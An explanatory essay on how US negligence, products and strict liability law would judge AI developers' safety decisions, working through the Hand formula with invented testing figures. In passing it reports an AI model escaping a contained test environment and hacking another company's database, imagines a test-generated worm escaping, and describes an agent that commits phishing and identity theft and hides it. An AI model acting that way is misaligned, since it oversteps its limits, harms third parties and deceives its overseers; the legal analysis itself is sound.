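# Legal standards of care for AI developers' safety decisions

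## How negligence law judges a safety decision after harm

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, usually for money. It differs from criminal law, where the state prosecutes, and from contract law, where the parties agree on their obligations beforehand. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges have made most of it case by case, though legislatures can change it. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary on the early suits against chatbot companies, lists tort law's aims as compensating the injured, deterring excessive risk and righting wrongs.

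Negligence, the most general claim in tort law, is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. It applies to AI developers as it does to drivers, hospitals and builders. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the duty does not come from a contract, and a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Someone injured by an AI system, even someone who never used it, can therefore ask a court to decide whether the developer was careful enough in testing, protecting and releasing it. The court judges the developer's decisions after the harm, which may be years after they were made.

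### The four elements

Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. The cyclist (the plaintiff) sues the driver (the defendant) and has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

A duty of care is the legal obligation to take care towards a given person and against a given kind of harm. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a torts casebook, quotes the modern rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under that rule, people whose conduct creates risks to others ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care not to cause them physical harm. Driving plainly creates such risks, so lawyers would not dispute that drivers have this duty.

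Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, which is usually the care a reasonably careful person would have taken in the same situation. The test is objective. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of a professional racing driver and a newly licensed teenager, whom the law holds to the same level of care on the road. Reasonable care does not mean avoiding all risk. The AI policy newsletter fathomai compares driving at night, which is risky but not in itself negligent, with driving at night far above the speed limit on a winding residential road, which may well be.

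Causation has two parts. First, the careless part of the driver's conduct must have made the difference, so that the leg would not have broken without it. If the car also had a broken rear lamp, that was careless too, but it had nothing to do with the crash. Second, the harm must be close enough in kind to the danger. Lawyers have traditionally called this proximate cause. The Third Restatement uses the phrase "scope of liability", and the key question there is whether the harm was of the same general type that made the conduct wrongful (Steenson 2023). A broken leg meets this test because people should stop at red lights to avoid causing such injuries. If the noise of the crash made a man three streets away drop a vase, a court would probably not hold the driver liable for the vase.

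A negligence claim requires damage. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and injures nobody may get a ticket, but no one can sue him for negligence. The damage is typically bodily injury or broken property. Courts often reject claims for lost profits alone, or for distress with no physical component, though both rules have exceptions. An AI developer that takes a reckless risk is therefore not liable for negligence if no damage results.

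The cyclist must prove all this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each element is more likely true than not. That is easy enough for a cyclist with a witness, but a person injured by an AI system may find causation much harder to prove. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a plaintiff who claims that the developer tested too little must show that more testing would have led the developer to withhold the model, or to add a safeguard that would have prevented the injury.

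### Judge and jury

The judge decides whether a duty existed, and the jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it. The details vary from state to state. Smith (2023) traces the change in Iowa, where until 2009 judges considered the relationship between the parties, the foreseeability of the harm and public policy when deciding whether a duty existed. Iowa then adopted the Third Restatement's definition, which takes foreseeability out of the duty question. Steenson writes that under this approach judges still make the policy decisions, while jurors decide foreseeability and, if reasonable minds could differ, whether the conduct lacked reasonable care.

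Whether a judge or a jury decides an issue affects how far the decision reaches and how early a case can end. A ruling of "no duty" is, in Choi's words, "a blanket judgment that an entire category of claims" falls outside negligence law, whereas a jury's verdict settles one dispute. In a suit over a criminal's use of an AI model, a judge could find the crime unforeseeable and end the case early if the state still treats foreseeability as part of duty. In a state that follows the Third Restatement, the same argument would more often have to wait for the jury. In most negligence cases, though, nobody contests duty.

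Ramakrishnan notes that jurors tend to decide breach and causation together in a general verdict, which is a finding for one side or the other, normally without an explanation. A developer could therefore lose at trial and still not know which omitted test or missing safeguard the jurors thought unreasonable.

### Where a lawsuit can end

A defendant's first chance to end a case is a motion to dismiss. Before any evidence is examined, the judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. OpenAI was at this stage in November 2026, having asked a Florida federal court to dismiss amended suits by survivors and victims' families over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

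If the suit survives, each side must give the other relevant documents and make witnesses available. An AI company's documents could include internal test results and messages about a release date. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when no reasonable jury could find for the opponent on the evidence. An appeals court can reverse that ruling. In a case that did not involve AI, Hoyt sued a business called Gutterz and lost at summary judgment. The Iowa Court of Appeals reversed because Hoyt had raised factual questions about foreseeability that bore on both breach and the scope of liability. The case later went to the Iowa Supreme Court.

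Few cases reach a verdict, and the losing side can still challenge it. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a California trial in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor. The companies asked the judge to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. The judge refused on June 9, 2026, and Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

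The parties can settle at any of these points. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that the vast majority of viable tort claims end this way, since litigation is expensive and burdensome for both sides. In a settlement, the plaintiff drops the claim, usually for money, and no judge or juror decides whether the defendant was careless. That question also goes undecided when a court dismisses a case because the defendant owed no duty of care. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major suit over a chatbot built on a large general-purpose model. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had grown intensely attached to a chatbot, died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025, and in January 2026 the defendants were reported to have agreed to settle it along with four related suits, so no jury considered whether the company had taken reasonable care.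 Cases that do reach final judgment can take years or even decades, so rulings on what a careful AI developer does will accumulate slowly.

### Review after the fact and permission in advance

Under negligence law, a company decides for itself whether to act, without anyone's approval, and if someone gets hurt, the injured person has to make the case against it. A licensing scheme instead requires the company to make the case for safety and get a regulator's approval before it acts, as a drug maker in the United States must before selling a new medicine. A regulator can also refuse a dangerous plan that would have happened to cause no harm, which a negligence court cannot do.

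Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that judging safety decisions after harm suits a fast-moving technology, because courts can consider each case on its merits and nobody has to keep a rulebook up to date. They also argue that an industry will find it harder to influence many courts in many states than a single agency. If they had to choose, however, they would still prefer regulation. The newsletter fathomai objects that the standard of care emerges only after people have been injured, and that judges and jurors without expertise set it. It gives the example of a juror who must decide whether an AI company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and disorderly. The objection about expertise is the weaker one, because juries already decide technical questions in medical cases with the help of expert witnesses. The delay is a more serious problem, because the tests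 in dispute may be obsolete by the time of the verdict, and a ruling on them would give other developers little guidance.

The United States has not yet made this choice. California and New York require safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models, but neither state requires developers to get permission in advance. Ramakrishnan calls the existing advance regulation "anemic" and expects tort law to be the main form of governance until that changes.

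### The decisions a court might examine

A safety decision is a developer's choice about testing, safeguards, model security, internal use, release or monitoring. A jury could have to judge any of these choices.

Developers decide early how long to test a model and what to test for. They evaluate what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and what it tends to do, such as encourage a suicidal user. More testing reveals more of these abilities and tendencies, but it cannot reveal all of them. Ramakrishnan explains that a little further training or added software can substantially raise a model's performance, so people may discover the most effective ways of drawing out a dangerous ability only after release. Testing can also cause harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm during an assessment; the worm escapes the test environment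 and spreads to millions of machines.

A developer also chooses which safeguards to use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, checking users' age or identity, and running software that flags suspicious behaviour. None of these is foolproof. Ramakrishnan cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although the best-protected ones took longer to break and required more sophisticated attacks.

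Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it and, with modest technical skill, remove its safeguards. Developers are therefore making a safety decision when they choose how well to guard the weights against employees, criminals and foreign states, and which outside testers to trust with a copy.

Developers also use their strongest models inside the company, mainly to speed up their own research, and sometimes long before the public sees them. This poses a real risk. Ramakrishnan reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database.

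Release is probably the safety decision most people think of. The developer can keep the weights and let the public use the model only through a website or a programming interface (closed release), post the weights for anyone to download (open release), or give selected users access first, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with a model whose hacking ability worried it. A jury might have to take into account the benefits of open release, which lets outside researchers study the model and reduces a few large companies' control over the technology.

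The last factor is monitoring, and how much of it is possible depends on how the developer released the model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, correct bad behaviour and cut off a user, but it can do none of that once the weights are public. A lawsuit over the lack of monitoring of an open model would therefore really be about the decision to publish the weights.

For each choice, jurors would have to compare the risk with the burden of a more careful alternative. Courts often state this comparison as the Hand formula, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

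### Strict liability, products liability and the place of AI

An injured person can sometimes win damages without proving negligence. If the driver who hit the cyclist had braked at the red light but the brakes had failed, the cyclist could sue the car's maker. In a negligence claim, the jury would decide whether the maker took reasonable care in designing, building and checking the brakes. Under products liability, the special rules for harm from defective products, the jury would decide whether the brakes were defective, and a single bad brake could be enough even if the factory's inspections were good. Under pure strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was, so the cyclist would need to prove only that the car caused the injury. Courts reserve that rule for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated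 area, which do not include driving.

Products liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mix of standards, some strict and some close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state. California's model jury instruction on one kind of design defect, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, is a good example. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and other disadvantages would have been. Much of this would be familiar from a negligence trial, but here the defendant bears the burden of proof on risks and benefits, and the jurors judge the product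 rather than anyone's conduct.

For an AI company that last difference could matter a great deal. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself. Nobody designed that behaviour, which arose in training and went unnoticed because the company tested too little. Ramakrishnan thinks that asking jurors about "an alternative design" in such a case is likely to confuse them. The question fits even less well if employees failed to watch for misuse. The law professor Catherine Sharkey, a leading defender of products liability for AI, replies that a plaintiff can cite choices about training data and testing to support a products claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but believes that the focus on design will distort how much weight those choices get. He also concedes that in many states a plaintiff can bring negligence and products claims together. That may not solve the problem, because courts sometimes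 require the jury's findings on the two claims to be consistent. A California appeal court, for example, held that jurors could not find that the design of a General Motors car was not defective and also find the company negligent in designing it.

Whether AI models are "products" is unsettled. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most common answer for software appeared to be no, unless it came inside a physical product. Since then the cases have moved somewhat the other way. The judge in *Garcia* treated the chatbot as a product, and a Missouri appeal court did the same for Lyft's ride-hailing app. But a California state court refused in 2023 to treat social media platforms as products, and no state court has clearly settled the question for software in general. In October 2026 OpenAI was still arguing, in the Florida State University suits, that ChatGPT cannot be considered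 a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

Strict liability claims for abnormally dangerous activities are less likely to succeed than negligence claims. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Advanced AI development could conceivably qualify, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, but judges are reluctant to add activities to this category, and they rarely apply the doctrine to a manufacturer after a dangerous object has left its control.

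Ordinary negligence is the one form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Ramakrishnan. The duty of care covers any conduct that creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm, so a court doesn't have to decide first whether a model is a product or a service. Negligence also covers cases that products liability would miss even if every court called AI a product, because products liability requires a sale or other commercial distribution. That requirement excludes harm from badly guarded weights that are stolen, from models the developer is using in-house, and almost certainly from models released openly without a commercial motive.

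Courts have yet to work out how careful negligence law requires a developer of general-purpose models to be, and standard jury instructions give little help. California's negligence instruction requires jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, but it does not specify how many weeks of testing such a person would have done.

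## Weighing risk against the cost of precaution

The best-known statement of how to weigh a risk against the burden of avoiding it comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. A tug came to collect a different barge nearby, and two men from the tug adjusted the ropes between the *Anna C* and the pier until they were satisfied. The ropes gave way, all six barges drifted off in the wind and tide, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C* near her bottom. Tugs close by had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she tipped over and sank. Her bargee, the man whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore the previous evening and had been away for 21 hours when the barges broke loose.

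The companies involved went to court over who should pay, and one question was whether the barge's owner had been careless because its bargee was absent. Judge Learned Hand answered it in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a ruling of the federal appeals court in New York. He went through about a century of earlier cases on unattended vessels and found no general rule in them. There could not be one, he explained, because the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away, the gravity of the injury if she does, and the burden of adequate precautions. He then suggested that algebra might make the idea clearer. If P is the probability, L the injury and B the burden, the owner is liable when

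B < P × L

Lawyers now call this the Hand formula. Hand put no numbers into it, but used it to explain why the answer changes with place and time. The danger is greater when a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbour where tugs are constantly shifting barges. But the bargee has to go ashore sometimes, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Hand ruled only that, in a harbour as busy as New York's in wartime, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for his absence.

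The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, which a bargee on board could have prevented. It recovered in full for the hole that the propeller made in the collision, because the two men from the tug would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the ropes.

Courts still use Hand's three variables. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces the Third Restatement's version, which lists the primary factors as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions to eliminate or reduce the risk. Because the test concerns foreseeable harm, jurors should use the probability a reasonable developer would have estimated before release, even though they know the harm happened.

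Taken literally, Hand's formula compares the burden with the whole expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. That works if the precaution would remove the risk entirely. Most precautions only reduce it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of one omitted precaution and the expected harm that this one precaution would have avoided. If it would have cut the probability from P₀ to P₁, leaving it out is negligent when

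B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

This is the marginal form of the formula. When a precaution would make the harm less severe rather than less likely, as with the bargee and the pumps, the reduction in L replaces the reduction in P.

### Four more weeks of testing

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could test a new model for four more weeks before release, at a cost of $20 million in staff, computing and lost sales. The extra testing would cut the chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage from 2% to 1%. It would therefore avoid 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, in expected harm. Because the avoided harm exceeds the cost of the testing, a developer that skips it is negligent.

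The developer does not have to keep testing until the risk is gone. Suppose another four weeks of testing would cost $20 million and cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.8%. That would avoid only $10 million of expected harm, so the developer can reasonably stop. A juror who applied the formula literally would get this wrong by comparing the $20 million with the entire remaining expected harm of $50 million.

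Dividing the cost by the harm gives the break-even point. $20 million is 0.4% of $5 billion, so the first four weeks of testing are worth their cost if they cut the chance of the accident by more than 0.4 percentage points. At trial, each side would call experts on how big the cut would have been. If their estimates run from 0.1 points to 1 point, the formula gives no single answer:

| Cut in the chance of the accident | Expected harm avoided | Cost of testing | Skipping the test is |
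|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $5 million | $20 million | not negligent |
| 0.4 points | $20 million | $20 million | at break-even |
| 1 point | $50 million | $20 million | negligent |

If the jurors average the estimates, the verdict still depends on how much they trust each expert, which the formula does not determine. If they give the lowest and highest estimates equal weight, the average cut is 0.55 points, which is worth $27.5 million, and the developer loses. If they trust the low estimate three times as much as the high one, the average is about 0.33 points, worth roughly $16 million, and the developer wins.

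### Objections to the formula

The obvious objection to weighing risk against the cost of precaution is that nobody knows the probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of many similar houses. A new AI model has no such records, because it differs from earlier models in ways its developer only partly understands. Testing adds another uncertainty, since developers test partly to find problems they don't know about and so can't say beforehand how much risk the testing will remove.

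One reply is that jurors rarely need the exact figure. In the example, they only have to decide whether the cut would have been more or less than 0.4 points, and often the answer will be clear. It will be clearer still if the plaintiff's lawyers choose the precaution well. A $1 million filter would be worth installing if it cut the chance of the accident by 0.02 points. If expert estimates for the filter also ranged from 0.1 points to 1 point, the disagreement would not matter, since even the lowest estimate is five times the break-even figure. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to focus on a cheap safeguard that the developer left out, where they can find one, and to treat the harder argument about weeks of testing as secondary.

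In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) defends a proposal to base some damages on a model's estimated risk of catastrophe. He points out that any programme for reducing AI risk, including regulation, rests at least implicitly on an estimate of how large the risk is. Regulators have to make their estimate before anything has gone wrong, whereas jurors have seen a particular system fail in a particular way. This is a fair answer to anyone who would replace juries with an agency, but it doesn't make the estimates any better, and jurors who have seen the failure may overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand.

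Estimating probabilities becomes a bigger problem as the potential harm grows. If the accident in the example would do $1 trillion of damage, the testing would be worth $20 million even if it cut the chance of an accident by only 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000. No expert could measure a difference that small. For harm on that scale, the formula requires almost any precaution with a plausible effect, and the parties end up disputing whether the scenario was plausible at all.

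Another objection is that some losses are hard to price. Jurors can add up the cost of replacing a flooded computer system, but they may reasonably doubt that a child's death has a dollar value they could weigh against a delayed release. Juries do put a figure on such losses, however, when they award damages to bereaved families, and a developer that left deaths out of its calculation would in effect value them at zero. The Restatement's wording also lets jurors judge that a harm was grave and the precaution easy without converting either into dollars, though this gives up most of the precision that made the algebra attractive.

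Jurors usually don't hear the formula either. California's standard instruction on negligence, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, mentions neither probability nor cost, only what a reasonably careful person would have done. Jurors may also dislike a company that weighed safety against money. The formula therefore describes jury deliberations poorly, but it still matters to lawyers, who must decide which omitted precaution to put at the centre of a case, and to judges, who must decide whether any reasonable jury could find the omission careless. It also matters to a developer's own staff, who must choose a release date long before any trial and have no better method of comparing their options.

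### Whether to release at all

A developer that does the four weeks of testing still releases a model with a 1% chance of a $5 billion accident. If the accident happens, the victims' lawyers cannot argue that the developer was negligent for skipping that testing. Unless they find another precaution it omitted, they have to argue that it should not have released the model.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, doubts that courts will consider that argument. He gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court would ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but would not normally consider whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects the same narrow inquiry for AI. Courts will examine whether the company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable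 to build a system with those abilities, given how little anyone knows about making such systems safe.

Economists distinguish care, which is how safely people do something, from activity level, which is whether and how much they do it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles increase the risk to pedestrians, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing them. Under strict liability, he would have to pay for any accident on the way, however well he drove, so he would have a reason to take the longer route only if the view was worth the added risk.

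The same reasoning applies to the decision to release the model. Suppose the developer expects to earn $30 million from it. If the developer has done the testing and negligence law requires nothing more, it owes nothing for an accident, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it must expect to pay an average of $50 million for the remaining harm, provided it has the money. It would then hold the model back or look for a new way to make it safer. Weil thinks the main advantage of strict liability is this incentive to look for new safety measures. No one yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, and a company that is liable only for omitting known precautions has little reason to look for new ones.

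In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil goes further, writing that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". He argues that negligence has "no purchase" on these failures because a court cannot name any reasonable precaution that the developer left out. In an example from Weil's 2025 essay, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities. It also hides what it has done, so a careful user would not have noticed. Under negligence law, the victims would have to prove that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have stopped the agent, and there may not have been one. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill to close this gap. Under the bill, the developer would be liable without proof of carelessness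 if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil is wrong about negligence law. He argues that releasing a model with a large remaining risk can be described as too much activity or equally as a lack of care in developing and releasing models, and he finds the second description more natural. He also cites cases in which judges accepted that doing something at all could be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball that hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if cricket could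 not be played somewhere without substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all".

These cases only partly support Ramakrishnan's argument. The rule in *Lance* covers a drug that nobody should take, whereas a general-purpose AI model will nearly always help many of its users. The cricket club in *Bolton* won because the chance of hitting someone was so small that the club did not have to guard against it. Still, the cases refute the claim that negligence law can never apply to the decision to go ahead. A plaintiff could argue, as in *Lance*, that a particular model was too dangerous to release in any form, or that the company should have held it back until it understood an ability that worried its own staff.

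Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes refuse to hear such arguments, and the Third Restatement leaves room for a judge to rule that a company had no duty to refrain from making a product. But he believes judges don't question the truck driver's decision to drive, even on a scenic route, because social norms permit it. No such norm, he argues, permits a company to release a system that may behave dangerously on the ground that the behaviour would be hard to predict. If a model encouraged a child to kill himself, he thinks few judges would keep the case from the jury, and jurors given California's plain instruction would not care whether an economist called the mistake one of care or of activity. If the company told them it could not reduce the risk but released the model anyway, he argues, it could face punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish.

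Ramakrishnan adds that in the suits he examined, developers defended themselves by saying that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none claimed that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. OpenAI, for example, answered the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, by citing its thorough testing before release and the model's safety scores. Ramakrishnan treats these defences as evidence for his side, but they fit Weil's prediction just as well. A company that cites its testing wants the court to judge the testing, and if that defence succeeds, the court may never consider whether the company should have released the model with the remaining risk.

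The disagreement is partly about how judges will rule, and there are too few rulings to settle it. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger on the law as written, since a jury can find the decision to release careless if a judge lets it consider the question. Weil's is stronger on what usually happens, because it is easier to show a jury that a developer omitted a test than to persuade it to weigh all of a model's benefits against all its risks. Much will depend on the size of the remaining risk. A jury might find it outrageous to accept a 1% chance of a $5 billion accident for $30 million of revenue, but a judge would probably not let a jury consider a claim about a small remaining risk in a model that millions of people use for ordinary work.

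### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts could in principle adopt Weil's solution without a new statute by adding advanced AI development to the short list of abnormally dangerous activities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for this and compares AI with blasting for tunnels and mines, where debris may land somewhere unexpected even if everyone is careful. Under the Third Restatement, an abnormally dangerous activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

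Weil believes that frontier AI development clearly meets the condition about common usage, at least for now, because it takes enormous computing power. In an online discussion, he rejected the suggestion that he thought the classification very unlikely, quoting his own paper to show that he expected the dispute to be over the other condition, the risk that remains after reasonable care. That risk is difficult for a plaintiff to prove because the worst accidents that people fear from AI have not happened, whereas blasting has a long record of accidents despite good practice.

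Ramakrishnan also objects that courts are reluctant to apply the doctrine to a company that has parted with the dangerous object. They have held, for example, that the danger of a gun lies in its improper use and not in its sale. He expects models with dangerous abilities to become common as well. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese open models would match his company's strongest hacking model within a year and a half. Once enough companies were developing such models, the activity might no longer count as uncommon. This is a strange feature of the test, because the danger to the public would be growing at the same time.

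The third objection is that it would be hard to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid without human help would probably qualify. It is less clear how a court should treat a model that finds security flaws in sophisticated software, or one that finds them only in simple software. Ramakrishnan argues that the differences that matter between these models are how much harm each is likely to cause and how strong a reason the developer has to release it. A jury would consider the same questions in a negligence case, so the strict rule would bring back the inquiry it was supposed to avoid.

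A legislature could settle the matter by statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published a model state bill that declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Because the bill limits strict liability to catastrophes, it avoids some of the need to draw lines between models based on their abilities, although someone still has to define a catastrophe. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes growing support in the tort literature for going much further and imposing strict liability for all AI harms, and warns against doing so.

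### Benefits to people who pay nothing

The main economic argument against strict liability for AI is that it discourages developers from providing benefits they can't charge for. Ramakrishnan's best example is a developer deciding how freely its chatbot should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid a mistake, but a few want to harm themselves. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will train the chatbot to refuse far more often than is good for the public. If it must pay only when the decision to answer was unjustified, it has no such reason to refuse.

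Suppose the chatbot's answers are worth $10 million a year to users, while the developer earns $1 million from providing them and the expected harm is $3 million. Society gains $7 million a year if the chatbot answers. Under strict liability, the developer would earn $1 million and pay $3 million in damages on average, so it would do better to have the chatbot refuse. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing if the jury agrees that the benefits justified the answers, so it keeps providing them. Economists call the $9 million that the developer cannot collect an external benefit, and Ramakrishnan argues that general-purpose AI models are likely to produce large external benefits because they have so many uses. He makes the same argument about a model that helps doctors with diagnoses. If companies were automatically liable whenever a patient died after the model suggested a plausible but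 wrong diagnosis, they would be discouraged from offering the service at all. He does not extend the argument to plain malfunctions, such as a chatbot inventing medical facts, because those are usually a sign of carelessness.

In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a dangerous machine, an English judge said roughly that a business should close if it cannot pay for the damage it does. Ramakrishnan replies that real markets don't work so neatly, and that lawsuits have probably driven worthwhile vaccines off the market. Liability can also change which customers a company serves. A developer might stop offering chatbots to the general public, some of whom are mentally ill, and sell the same technology to businesses instead, even if the public would have gained more from it.

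Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, accepts that external benefits exist. In a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that the best policy combines strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, with subsidies for the good they do. Weil takes the same view of AI. He mentions grants, tax credits and prizes, and notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies. He thinks excusing developers from paying for accidents is a badly targeted subsidy because it rewards risky projects along with useful ones.

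The medicine example shows the practical problem with this answer. Suppose the government gives the developer a grant of $5 million a year for its contribution to public health. The developer still loses $2 million a year by answering questions about doses, so it takes the grant and trains the chatbot to refuse. Only a payment tied to the answers would change its decision. The government would then have to decide how much each answer was worth for each user, across every use of a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will pass such a scheme, or that any agency would have the expertise to run it. Shavell's argument is sound economics, but until such a subsidy exists, a court choosing a liability rule has to consider what developers will do without it.

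Weil's better reply is that developers often don't have to choose between risk and usefulness. A company facing strict liability could refuse every medical question, but it could instead improve the chatbot's ability to recognise distressed users, and if that is cheap enough, the public loses little. Strict liability also spares courts a difficult judgement about what care a highly technical business requires. The strength of this reply depends on how well developers can separate harmful uses from good ones. A user's distress may be apparent in conversation, but someone who asks for ordinary code and later misuses it may give no sign.

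Ramakrishnan's comparison understates negligence law's own difficulty with external benefits. Perry (2024) argues that the usual test ignores a precaution's effects on third parties. In his example, a bus driver could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm. The passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and the delay would also deprive patients of $480 worth of care. Slowing down would therefore cost $530 in total, more than the harm it avoids, yet under the traditional definition a driver who doesn't slow down is negligent.

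The same thing could happen with the four weeks of testing. Suppose the delay would deprive people outside the company of $40 million in benefits, perhaps because hospitals would get a diagnostic tool a month later. Adding the developer's own $20 million brings the cost to $60 million, more than the $50 million of harm avoided. Counting all costs, the developer was right to release the model, but a jury that counts only the developer's own burden will find the release negligent. Ramakrishnan has a partial answer. The Second Restatement's account of unreasonable risk refers to the social utility of the defendant's conduct, which could include benefits to strangers. Judges can also dismiss a whole category of claims if liability would have intolerable consequences for the community. He concedes that judges may get the balance wrong, and that even under negligence the cost of defending lawsuits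 may discourage developers from offering useful things.

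## Ordinary prudence, industry custom or a professional standard

To apply the Hand formula, jurors need some idea of the precautions a careful developer would have considered. They usually get it by comparing the developer with someone else, and the verdict can depend on the comparison chosen.

Suppose three companies sell similar chatbots and check how they respond when a user mentions suicide, but only in short exchanges. A user of one talks to it every day for two months and then takes his own life. His family's expert testifies that the chatbot's safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, and that a $500,000 test would have revealed the problem before release. The company replies that neither of its rivals ran that test.

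In an ordinary negligence case, the reply is useful evidence for the company but doesn't decide the matter. If courts treated AI engineers as they treat doctors, it would be close to a complete defence.

### Ordinary prudence

The company cannot win just by showing that it did its honest best. English judges rejected that defence in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Neighbours had repeatedly warned a farmer that his hayrick might catch fire, but he thought it wouldn't. It did, and the fire spread to nearby buildings. He had to pay because the judges judged him by what a person of ordinary prudence would have done, not by whether he sincerely thought the hayrick was safe. Law teachers commonly use the case to introduce the reasonable person (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*).

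Showing that everyone else was equally careless is also not a complete defence. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when they met a gale, and two barges sank off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, decided the case for the Second Circuit in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In the passage reprinted in Whitney's *Economics 319*, Hand found that only one line equipped its tugs with radios. Other owners relied on sets that belonged to the crew and were "partly a toy".

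Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. A suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if the crew maintained it, and gave the barges a great deal of protection. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Judges have since quoted the Second Circuit's opinion in disputes as different as a train derailment and a shipment of temperature-sensitive cargo.

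Custom still matters under this rule. If the two rival chatbot companies had tested long conversations, the family could use that to prove that the test was practical and affordable. Since neither did, the family has to prove those points another way, probably through expert witnesses, and the jurors may wonder why nobody in the business thought of the test.

Hand had an easy case, because radios were cheap and people already knew they worked. Many AI safety techniques are not like that. Choi argues that a reasonable developer must know the commonly used techniques but need not adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. The long-conversation test is only a longer version of one all three companies already ran, so a jury could reasonably treat it like the radio. If the only remedy had been an experimental training method from a paper published a month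 before release, the company would have a much better defence.

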